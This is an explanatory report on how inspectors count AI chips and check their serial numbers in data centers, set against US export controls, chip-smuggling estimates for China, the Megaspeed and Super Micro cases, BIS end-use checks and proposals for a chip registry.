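# Physical counts and serial-number checks of AI chips in data centers

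## What an inventory check of AI chips must establish

In an inventory check of AI chips, a checker visits a data center or warehouse, reads the serial numbers on the equipment and compares them with a list of the numbers that should be there. Accountants have long counted stock in much the same way. The chips are accelerators, processors built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200. They are small and cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and US law limits where they may go.

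Someone may want a count of AI chips because a company has recorded a purchase, a government has licensed an export, or a cloud provider has claimed to own a certain amount of computing power. Outsiders then depend on paperwork about machines they have never seen, and the paperwork is sometimes false. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

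### US chip controls and why location matters

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In October 2023 it tightened the limits and extended them to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In April 2025 it added a license requirement for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits, then lifted it in July. Since December 2025 it has allowed sales of the stronger H200 to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that this eases Chinese AI firms' shortage of computing power in the short term and does not appear to alter China's push to make its own chips. The latest rule, of November 16, 2026, requires a license for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also bars China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy, according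 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

Under these rules, the same server can be legal in one building and illegal in another. Export officials use "diversion" to mean moving controlled goods to a place, buyer or use that the rules do not allow. Foreign resellers can be liable for it as well as American exporters, because the controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. The controls have little force inside China. Selling export-controlled chips is not an offense there, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *Diversion and resale* (2026), so dealers can trade them fairly openly once they have crossed the border. Inspectors are therefore most likely to detect diversion at the place where the chips were supposed to stay.

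### Estimates of how many chips have reached China

Nobody knows the true number. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it the most important thing for the December 2026 hearings to determine, and Huang did not give it. Estimates combine a few known cases with assumptions about the unknown ones.

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner does not name the source of the estimate, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 chips, which has a 90 percent confidence interval of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's headline number is higher, at 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million), because it measures computing power in H100-equivalents, and a newer chip such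 as the B200 counts as more than one H100.

Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. One starts from indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate sales channels, which add up to about 157,000 chips. The researchers lowered this count to allow for error in the allegations, then scaled it up to include undetected cases. They assumed that 10 to 80 percent of diversion has been detected, with a median of 25 percent. (A note to the same report gives the range as 10 to 60 percent.) The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If investigators know of 100,000 diverted chips, the total is a million at a detection rate of 10 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent.

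The other method starts from journalists' reports on chip dealers in China. For 2024, the model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold, roughly 38 to 150 dealers and 200 to 12,000 chips, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. The median estimate through 2025 is 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export cases and 700,000 from the dealer reports. The published estimate combines the two.

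Earlier estimates are similar. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. This agreement adds less support than independent estimates would, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled its dealer estimate on the same CNAS work.

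About 130,000 of the 157,000 chips Epoch AI has documented come from two cases, the prosecution of men connected with the server maker Super Micro and the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The allegations in both cases remain unproven. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China.

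Epoch AI's entry for Megaspeed is based on a physical count. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it audited the company in late 2025. Epoch AI recorded the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, with a range that starts at zero. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Nvidia has not said how many it found in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, nearly a third of the documented chips drop out of Epoch AI's tally.

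Other evidence suggests a higher total. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments through which about 240,000 banned chips reached China. The report is based on two people who know her. That number would exceed everything on Epoch AI's list, but the claim is unproved and may overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. Trade statistics also hint at a higher total. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted only the chips mentioned by name in six months of government records and trade data, and considers its own total almost certainly too low. A total in the hundreds of thousands seems most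 reasonable, but there is little basis for a more exact figure.

### Chips, servers and racks

A checker has to decide what to count, because accelerators come in nested packages. The simplest form is a card that plugs into an ordinary server. Large AI installations mostly use modules, which technicians mount in groups of eight on a shared circuit board called a baseboard. Nvidia's own DGX B200 server holds eight B200 modules, two Intel processors and two switch chips that connect the accelerators to one another. Other server makers fit the same kind of baseboard into their own machines. Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU baseboard*, for example, includes a numbering scheme that matches each socket on the board to a slot in the server's management software. The largest package is the rack-scale system, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 accelerators in trays that slide into a single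 rack.

Serial numbers, the makers' unique identifiers, exist at every one of these levels.

| Level | What it contains | Where a checker finds the serial number |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | One card or module | On a printed label, and in the device itself when it has power |
| Baseboard | Eight modules and their connections | In a field of its own, through the server's management controller |
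| Server | Baseboard, ordinary processors, storage, power supplies | On the server maker's label on the case |
| Rack-scale system | Dozens of accelerators in trays | On the chassis, and through the accelerators inside it |

All Nvidia accelerators carry a visible label and a barcode, according to the company's guide to finding serial numbers (Nvidia, 2023). An operator can also read the serial number with a short software command or, in many servers, through the management controller, a small separate computer that supervises the machine, though some controllers cannot list it. According to Nvidia's manual for the command, the number in software matches the printed one, but several processors on one board may share a board serial number. Each processor also has a unique identifier, the UUID, which appears on no label, so checking both the label and the UUID requires physical inspection and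 software. On newer machines, software can also identify the chassis that holds an accelerator. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) lists fields for the chassis serial number and the accelerator's slot and tray.

An inventory check can count servers or the accelerator modules inside them, and the choice affects what it can reveal. A thousand eight-chip servers hold 8,000 accelerators only if every socket is full, and a checker who reads only the labels on the cases will not notice that someone has removed modules. To identify the modules themselves, the checker must either open the servers and read the modules' labels or switch the servers on and read the serial numbers in software. Accelerators also move between servers for innocent reasons such as repairs, so a checker can usually explain a module in the wrong server from the repair log. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip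 Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 accelerators at a US supercomputing center in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

### Five claims that need different evidence

The statement that a company "has 10,000 chips in Malaysia" combines at least five claims: that the chips exist, that they are genuine, that they are in Malaysia, that the list of them is complete, and that the company controls them. Any of these can be false while the others are true.

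It is easiest to test whether the listed chips exist. The checker picks serial numbers from the list and asks staff to show the hardware with those numbers. This is called a list-to-floor check. If staff cannot produce an item, the checker treats it as missing until someone explains where it went.

A fake can carry a matching label, so an inventory check must also establish that the hardware is genuine. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that inspectors saw non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers on them. Running hardware provides better evidence. Recent accelerators support attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity cryptographically with a built-in key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation for confirmation, since attestation takes more time and resources.

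Attestation alone does not establish where a chip is, because a chip can reply over a network from anywhere. To establish location, somebody has to visit the machine or measure something that depends on distance, such as the delay in the chip's replies. A visit establishes location only for that day and that building. There can even be a dispute about which buildings hold the chips. Grunewald recounts that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data center operators in the Megaspeed audit, but two of the eight said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

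A careful count can mislead most badly when the list being checked is incomplete. Suppose a company receives 10,000 accelerators, sells 4,000 of them illegally and gives the inspector a list of the remaining 6,000. Every item on the list is present and genuine, so the company passes. The inspector can discover the missing 4,000 only through records from someone other than the company, such as the manufacturer's shipping data or customs filings. The inspector can also pick hardware on site and look for it on the list. This floor-to-list check can reveal equipment that the company failed to record, but not equipment that has left the site.

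Control of a chip depends on legal and commercial arrangements that its label does not show. The evidence is in purchase contracts, leases, loan agreements, company registers and records of who uses the machines. Megaspeed installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and Alibaba reportedly lent it money with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. An inspector could find every server in its proper rack and learn nothing about these arrangements. Such rentals were generally legal when Megaspeed made them, as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Control matters much more under the November 2026 rule because the rule limits renting.

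### Who does the checking

Financial auditors examine a company's accounts and report to its shareholders. At companies listed in the US, a committee of the board hires and oversees them. They check whether the equipment on the balance sheet exists, belongs to the company and is worth roughly what the accounts state. To do this, they use test counts, comparing selected items with the asset register, the company's list of its equipment. They accept errors too small to mislead an investor. A server in the wrong country may matter little to them if the company still owns it and can use it, but an export official may treat its location alone as a violation.

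The compliance teams of chip and server makers answer to management, which earns money from the sales they review. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) describes a team at Nvidia that evaluates potential sales, investigates customers and looks for red flags, now with a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. The team mainly checks whether the company may lawfully make a sale. According to Avellar and Grunewald, makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller means to divert them. A seller must ask questions when there are warning signs and may not deliberately stay ignorant. Even so, a maker has much less reason than a government to trace a chip through its third or fourth owner. Makers also visit customers for other purposes. According to a press account quoted by Epoch AI, a broker's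 $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see that the equipment was properly installed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces export controls. It answers to the secretary of commerce and, through its budget and oversight hearings, to Congress. BIS tries to establish whether a controlled item is still with the buyer, in the place and use that the rules allow. It relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' disclosures of their own violations, and end-use checks, which are inspections of foreign buyers before or after delivery. It can impose civil penalties itself, while the Justice Department brings criminal cases. Avellar and Grunewald judge that limited funding and old technology restrict its reach, and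 they doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough.

Some favor a further kind of checker, an independent BIS-accredited auditor, but no such system exists yet. For now, the roles overlap. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, the company counting the chips had also profited from them.

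## Building the list of serial numbers that should be on site

Before a visit, the checker draws up an expected list of the serial numbers that should be at the site on the day of the count. If the list leaves out chips that the company received, nobody will look for them. If it includes chips that legitimately left the site, the checker will spend the visit looking for hardware that is not missing, and may start to dismiss real gaps as more errors in the list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a visit can be useful even without a list, because an inspector who expects a very large number of chips may find a building too small to hold them. That would reveal only very large discrepancies.

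The checker can first build a list from the records of other companies and agencies, then compare it with the owner's. This is slower than relying on the owner's list alone, but safer, because the owner is the party being checked. The checker can raise any differences before the visit or investigate them during it.

### The sales route from Nvidia to the data center

Some customers buy chips directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. A few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, also handle the chips. They rarely sell to the final customer and, according to Avellar and Grunewald, usually work through resellers, a scattered group of smaller firms around the world. A chip can therefore change hands four times before anyone installs it, going from Nvidia to a server builder, then to a distributor,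 a reseller and finally the data center's owner.

Serial numbers are easiest to match to their holders at the start of the supply chain. Nvidia can tell which modules it sent to which server builder, and the builder can record which eight modules went into each server. Further along, companies have less reason to track individual machines. A distributor can fill several orders from the same stock and invoice each by model and quantity. If a reseller then sells "16 eight-GPU servers" without recording their serial numbers, nobody further up the chain can tell which 16 they were. Even an invoice that lists every server's serial number may omit those of the modules inside.

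Sales records can also give the wrong location for chips. Singapore accounts for a large share of Nvidia's reported revenue, but TechPowerUp reported that, according to Nvidia, this figure reflects where it bills customers, not where the products end up. A checker who read such figures as deliveries would expect to find chips in Singapore that had gone straight to another country.

Repairing these broken links is slow. Once a foreign company owns the chips, an American checker may need access to that company's books and perhaps an inspection abroad. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip through the network is not feasible. They suggest instead tracing a random sample from the manufacturer to the final building, using the contracts, shipping papers and intake records at each step. They expect this to work best for the limited purpose of confirming that US companies and their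 foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

### Who controls each record

No single record contains everything that an expected list needs. Each has a different keeper and a different weakness.

| Record | Who controls it | How it can be wrong or forged |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's shipment records | Nvidia or the server builder | They may stop at the first buyer and miss every later resale |
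| License application | The exporter writes it and BIS keeps it | The buyer may have lied to the exporter about the user or the site |
| Export filing | The exporter or its freight forwarder submits it, and US agencies keep it | It covers what left the country, not what is still at the site |
| Import data | The customs authority of the importing country | The importer may misdescribe the goods or their value |
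| Delivery and intake logs | Carriers, warehouses and the buyer | A crate can arrive with the wrong contents, or leave again the next day |
| Asset register | The owner | The owner's staff can add, delete or change entries |

The maker's shipment records are the best starting point, since the maker assigned the serial numbers. A checker should ask for the serial numbers of the modules as well as the servers.

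Licenses and export filings are better evidence of who was supposed to receive the chips. *Part 748* of BIS's export regulations requires an exporter applying for a license to name the purchaser, any intermediary, the final recipient, and the end user if different. The exporter must give street addresses and may not name a bank or freight forwarder as the final recipient. Before the goods leave, the exporter also files shipment details electronically with the government. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can see these filings, but the public cannot, so a private auditor would need BIS to share them.

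BIS can work out quantities and end users from these two records, but Avellar and Grunewald note that they show cumulative shipments, not what is on site today. If a company imported 1,000 servers in 2024 and sold 300 of them in 2025, the total in the filings is still 1,000. The filings cover exports from the United States, so a server that a company assembles in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia may never appear in them, even though US controls apply to the chips inside.

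Customs data from the importing country can help fill that gap. Investigators used import records to work out how many chips Megaspeed had bought. Such data are more useful for totals than for identifying machines, and two countries' figures for the same trade can differ widely, as the Malaysian and Chinese figures for server shipments do.

Carriers usually have no stake in the outcome of the check, and their tracking data and waybills can confirm that a shipment reached an address. To learn what was in it, the checker needs the receiving report from the warehouse or data center, ideally one that staff made by scanning each serial number at the loading dock. After delivery, the asset register is usually the only record of each server's rack position and repairs, so the checker cannot do without it. It is also the easiest record to falsify, so the checker should ask for its history of changes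 along with the current version.

Sellers and buyers can forge any document they produce, or hide the real buyer behind layers of companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness and think that, used alone, these checks would work only against people of low to moderate sophistication. Comparing documents makes forgery harder, because a forged intake log has to match the carrier's and maker's records, which the forger does not control. A sensible rule is to treat a serial number as confirmed only when two records kept by different parties agree on where the chip went.

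### What US rules require companies to record

Companies that export or receive controlled goods must keep records of their transactions, but the ordinary recordkeeping rule does not cover inventory logs, according to Avellar and Grunewald. A company can therefore receive 10,000 controlled chips, file every invoice correctly, and still not be required to show BIS any record of where those chips are now.

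BIS has stricter requirements for operators in its Data Center Validated End User program, which it created in October 2024 through a rule titled *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Operators that pass a government review can receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, they must agree to on-site reviews and send BIS a report twice a year with their current inventory of the items they received and when they received them. BIS originally also asked who had received the items and how the operator was using the computing power, but it dropped both questions in the current version of the rule, which dates from January 2025.

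The January 2025 revision also added a longer set of conditions, BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. It requires a second report, filed twice a year, that accounts for the chips at each facility, including those the operator bought, transferred and installed, and those it lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale. Operators must maintain a chain of custody during shipping, take an inventory on receipt, and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. These are the strictest inventory duties in the US export rules for AI chips, and they would greatly help an inspector. But the facility accounts list chips by quantity and type, so the inspector would still have to ask the operator for the serial numbers.

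The program appears to be unused. Only companies on an official list may receive chips under it, and on May 17, 2026, BIS listed no data center operators, so nobody owed it the inventory reports. The five companies on the list, including Applied Materials and Boeing's joint venture in Tianjin, had the older, general kind of approval. The government had already created codes for data center shipments in its export filing system, according to the notice *New BIS License Types*.

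The legal status of the program's terms is also uncertain. BIS rewrote them as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for controlling chip exports worldwide, and announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. In July 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The text was still in the regulations in late August 2026. Avellar and Grunewald cite the program as a precedent for requiring inventory records from other buyers. It shows how to write such a requirement, but there is no experience yet of how well it works.

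A BIS rule of July 10, 2026, on the United Arab Emirates created a separate list of buyers that may receive advanced chips without a license. The list includes government agencies, subsidiaries of certain US cloud companies, and the Emirati companies G42 and Core42. The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives further notice. Exporting without a license is easier for the companies, but it leaves the checker with no license application to consult.

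The January 2026 rule on chips for China requires much more paperwork. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China and Macau. The exporter must report how many units it has shipped to US customers. It must also show that the exports will not delay American orders, and that the computing power sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what US customers have received from the same product. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

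An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the license application states. The rule does not require serial numbers, so the file on a licensed H200 shipment can describe the buyer's guards and customers in detail without identifying any of the chips. This seems a missed opportunity, because the laboratory already has access to the shipment and chooses its own sample. It could collect a complete list of serial numbers from the exporter and check some of them against the hardware. BIS would then have an expected list from a party with no stake in the sale.

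### An example with 10,000 chips

Suppose a company in Malaysia received 1,280 servers, each with eight accelerators. It later moved 24 of them to another of its sites and returned six to the maker as faulty. The maker has not yet sent replacements.

| Entry | Servers | Chips | Evidence from outside the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 1,280 | 10,240 | Maker's shipment records and carrier's delivery records |
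| Moved to another site | −24 | −192 | Carrier's records, and a check at the other site |
| Returned as faulty | −6 | −48 | Maker's record of the returned serial numbers |
| Expected on site | 1,250 | 10,000 | |

A checker with only the shipment records would expect 10,240 chips and conclude that 240 were missing, while one with only the owner's register would expect 10,000 and have to take the owner's word for the other 240. Either subtraction could easily hide a theft. For example, an owner could sell 24 servers on the black market and record them as moved, hiding the loss of 192 accelerators worth several million dollars. The checker should therefore add those 24 serial numbers to the expected list for the other site and have someone look for them there. Moving the servers may itself be a violation if the license or other approval covered only the original building.

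The complete list has 1,250 server numbers and 10,000 module numbers, with each module matched to a server. It also needs a cut-off, a date and time after which the checker records every movement separately. Suppose the owner produces the register on a Friday evening and the count begins the following Wednesday. If eight servers arrive in between and two leave for repair, the checker will find 1,256 servers and will need the receiving and dispatch papers for those days to confirm that the difference is legitimate. Shipments in transit can also cause mismatches. The maker may record a server as sold when it leaves the factory, while the buyer records it when it arrives, a week or more later. Around the end of a quarter, when many shipments may be on the way, the two sets of records can differ widely for innocent reasons.

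Repairs change which serial numbers are on site even when the total stays the same. The best available replacement rate is 0.45 percent a year, which Avellar and Grunewald take from *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025). That study followed 448 A100 and 608 H100 accelerators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. At that rate, the example site would replace 45 modules a year. If the owner last updated the register six months ago, about 22 of its serial numbers will belong to modules that have since been replaced, and the replacements' numbers will be missing, even though a count will still find exactly 10,000 modules.

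The rate of 0.45 percent is only a rough guide. The study covers 11.7 million hours of accelerator operation, or about 1,340 years for a single device, so that rate corresponds to only about six replacements. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 percent, or 20 to 100 replacements a year at the example site. Conditions also differ between sites, and the Illinois machines were in use only about half the time. The data on the H100s cover less than five months.

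Failures are much more common than replacements. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, by two Nvidia engineers (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), describes them as a daily certainty at sites with more than 10,000 accelerators. Many need only a reset or a restart, so the serial number stays where it was. A failure log is therefore not enough to explain a missing module. The owner should be able to produce a record of its removal and either a return receipt from the maker, a disposal certificate or the broken module itself. If the owner of the example site attributed 400 missing modules to a year of repairs, the checker would have good reason to doubt that explanation, because 400 is several times the high end of the estimate.

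### Proposals for a central registry

A checker could avoid much of this reconstruction if one organization kept a record of who holds each chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) traces this idea to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald, under which owners would have to report when they acquire a chip, transfer it or take it out of service. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead proposes requiring producers, sellers and resellers to report each transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a more ambitious registry that would track chips from the factory onward and also record each chip's location and declared use. Certified outside auditors would visit large data centers to confirm the entries.

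Avellar and Grunewald favor a registry run by BIS. Inspectors could draw random serial numbers from it, and analysts could look for inconsistencies between companies' reports.

Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department the power to build a similar list. The main bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), would require license holders to tell BIS promptly if they have credible information that a chip is in the wrong place or with the wrong user. According to a summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the department could also record the location and end user of each covered chip that a company exports, and require license holders to supply the information. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), mentions periodic on-site inventories as one way to comply. Another is for a US-headquartered company to certify that all its chips are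 accounted for, but the checker would then depend on the company's own register again.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (*Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). In July, Senate negotiators planned to include it in the annual defense bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026, posted by Senator Banks's office).

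The cost to the government looks modest. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. This estimate covers all of BIS's work under the bill, including new regulations and license processing, but not a worldwide registry with inspections. CBO also expected the cost to companies that do not need a license to stay below $214 million a year, because they would have the information readily available. That may be true of Nvidia and Dell, but it is less certain for a small reseller that has never recorded serial numbers.

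*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance features into chips, argues that a registry would be cheap to run and that a census could easily reach most data center chips, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority. But most diversion probably happens outside those companies. A registry could cover 95 percent of all chips and still miss many of the ones smugglers handle, if the gaps were among small resellers and newly formed cloud companies.

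Other objections are that manufacturers produce millions of chips a year, and that the chips are easy to move and have many ordinary uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also raises privacy concerns, and suggests limiting registration to certain chips or to large quantities, where individuals' interests matter less. Jurisdiction is a harder problem. BIS can require reports as a condition of a license, but following a chip through later sales abroad would require the cooperation of foreign resellers and governments, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this is feasible everywhere.

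A registry would also contain only what companies chose to report. It would not have exposed the relabeled replicas that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. Its main benefit would come from requiring both the seller and the buyer to report each sale, so that a buyer could not leave 4,000 chips off its list without contradicting the seller. If makers also registered every accelerator at the factory, BIS could look for serial numbers that no current owner had claimed, which would give its inspectors leads they lack today.

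A limited registry seems worth the cost. It could start with data center accelerators that need an export license, since BIS already has authority over those sales and the makers already assign serial numbers. Registering every chip in the world would cost far more and depend on governments that have little reason to cooperate.

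## Choosing which buyers and sites to visit

Even with a good list of serial numbers, a checker has to decide which buyers and sites to visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faces this choice on the largest scale, because it polices exports of every kind of controlled good and can visit only a small share of the buyers. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year.

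### How an end-use check works

Each end-use check concerns one export. BIS can make a pre-license check before the goods ship, to establish that the buyer is legitimate, or a post-shipment verification afterward, to see where the goods went. Only 54 of the 2025 checks were pre-license checks, so BIS usually doesn't visit a buyer until the goods have arrived.

*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, gives the most detailed public account of the procedure. Export compliance specialists search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations. They can pick exports that needed no license as well as those that did. Once a supervisor approves a check, the specialist tries to get the license, invoice and bill of lading from the exporter, though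 BIS does not require this.

The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the official who will make the visit arranges it with the US embassy and the host government. An American inspector has no right to enter a building in another country without permission, so a government can block a check by refusing or not replying. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to discourage this. If a government held up a check for 60 days, BIS would start moving the company onto its Unverified List, and after another 60 days onto the Entity List, which restricts American trade with the companies it names.

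Advance notice gives an honest operator time to find its records, but it also gives a dishonest one time to prepare the room, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

Export control officers, the BIS officials posted at embassies and consulates, made about 88 percent of the visits in 2025. Under its Sentinel Program, BIS can send two special agents from the United States to countries that no officer covers. The visitor tries to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as the rules allow, then writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist enters the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

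| Rating | When BIS gives it | What the specialist should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is using the item in line with the license and the rules | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation | Put the parties on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access or could not be found | Put the parties on the watch list and consider nominating them for the Unverified List |

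The watch list flags a company for closer screening when it next appears in a license application. The Unverified List is public and names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through a check. Under the export regulations, sellers may still ship to a listed company, but they may not use license exceptions and must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no license.

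An investigative lead can grow into a civil or criminal case. David Peters, the head of BIS's enforcement arm, told a House subcommittee that the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, but Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in late July that it had added no one since October 9, 2025 (letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026)), which means no failed check led to a listing during those months.

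### Officers, visits and money

BIS had 11 export control officers abroad as of 2025, according to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), and dozens of countries had no officer assigned. If those 11 made 88 percent of the year's 1,840 checks, each averaged nearly 150, or about three a week. An officer working at that pace can confirm that a machine tool is in the right factory, but has little time to count servers in a large data center.

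Only one of these officers covers Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Onni Aarne and Grunewald in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank. That territory includes Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where many of the suspected smuggling routes for AI chips begin.

There appears to be no public figure for the share of checks that concern AI chips. BIS's annual report counts pre-license and post-shipment checks separately but does not break them down by product. Aarne and Grunewald think the agency "likely" makes very few routine checks on AI chips. This is a guess, but the government's decision to have Nvidia do the counting at Megaspeed suggests it is right.

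BIS's leaders say they need more people. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The administration has asked to nearly double the agency's budget in fiscal 2027, with most of the increase going to enforcement.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
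|---|---|---|
| BIS as a whole | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The agency totals come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* and the other figures from Kessler. The enforcement unit had only $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to Peters. The 25 officials abroad are more than double the 11 officers there in 2025. Congress has recently paid for more officers, but the 25 may also include unfilled posts or other kinds of staff.

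The 40 additional posts would be for export control officers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. At the 2025 pace, the new officers could make nearly 6,000 more visits a year. They would make far fewer if they spent several days at each large data center, but for AI chips, longer visits are probably the better use of their time.

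It is harder to tell how many people BIS has lost. Warren's letter cites a 20 percent fall in staff, but that figure is for the whole Commerce Department.

### The inspector general's audit of May 2026

More visits will help only if BIS chooses them well and acts on the results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined both in its May audit, which covered goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus, not AI chips. Because BIS denies licenses for the most sensitive exports to those two countries, its specialists were mostly looking for goods that might be shipped there through other countries.

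The auditors started with all 2,988 end-use checks that BIS recorded in fiscal 2022 and 2023 and found 676 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS had rated 544 of these favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors examined 157 files, covering all of the unfavorable and unverified checks and 25 favorable ones that they picked by judgment. They also interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks, and their supervisors.

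The specialists had no common method for choosing shipments. BIS has a document that defines which transactions count as high risk, but most of them gave no sign of using it, and one was unfamiliar with it. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None formally assessed risk or recorded why they picked a shipment. They worked largely by hand, using database queries and spreadsheets to search millions of shipping records, a task a senior BIS official compared to finding a needle in a haystack.

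The inspector general had already reported inconsistent selection of checks in 2020. BIS responded by writing guides, which covered how to enter a check in the computer system but not how to choose which checks to do.

The case system lacked shipping papers or evidence from the visit for 111 of the 157 checks, or 71 percent. Specialists later found additional documents for 79 of these. For seven checks they could find nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors were therefore sometimes deciding a rating without the photographs or emails that the officer had collected.

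BIS also often failed to follow up on bad results. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, only 26 led to a prompt entry on the watch list, and 15 led to none. One entry took 706 days, and specialists made 19 entries only after the auditors asked about them. Only eight of the 94 checks led to a listing on the public Unverified List. One company ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it.

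BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It rejected one to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a numerical target would push officers to rush. It also noted that almost 20 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks had ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating, which it took as a sign that the checks work.

That is weak evidence because most of those results were unverified, meaning the officer could not complete the check. Some are informative, such as the missing premises in Hong Kong, but others may only show that a company did not answer. Even a high rate of confirmed violations would not show how many violations there were among the shipments BIS never selected.

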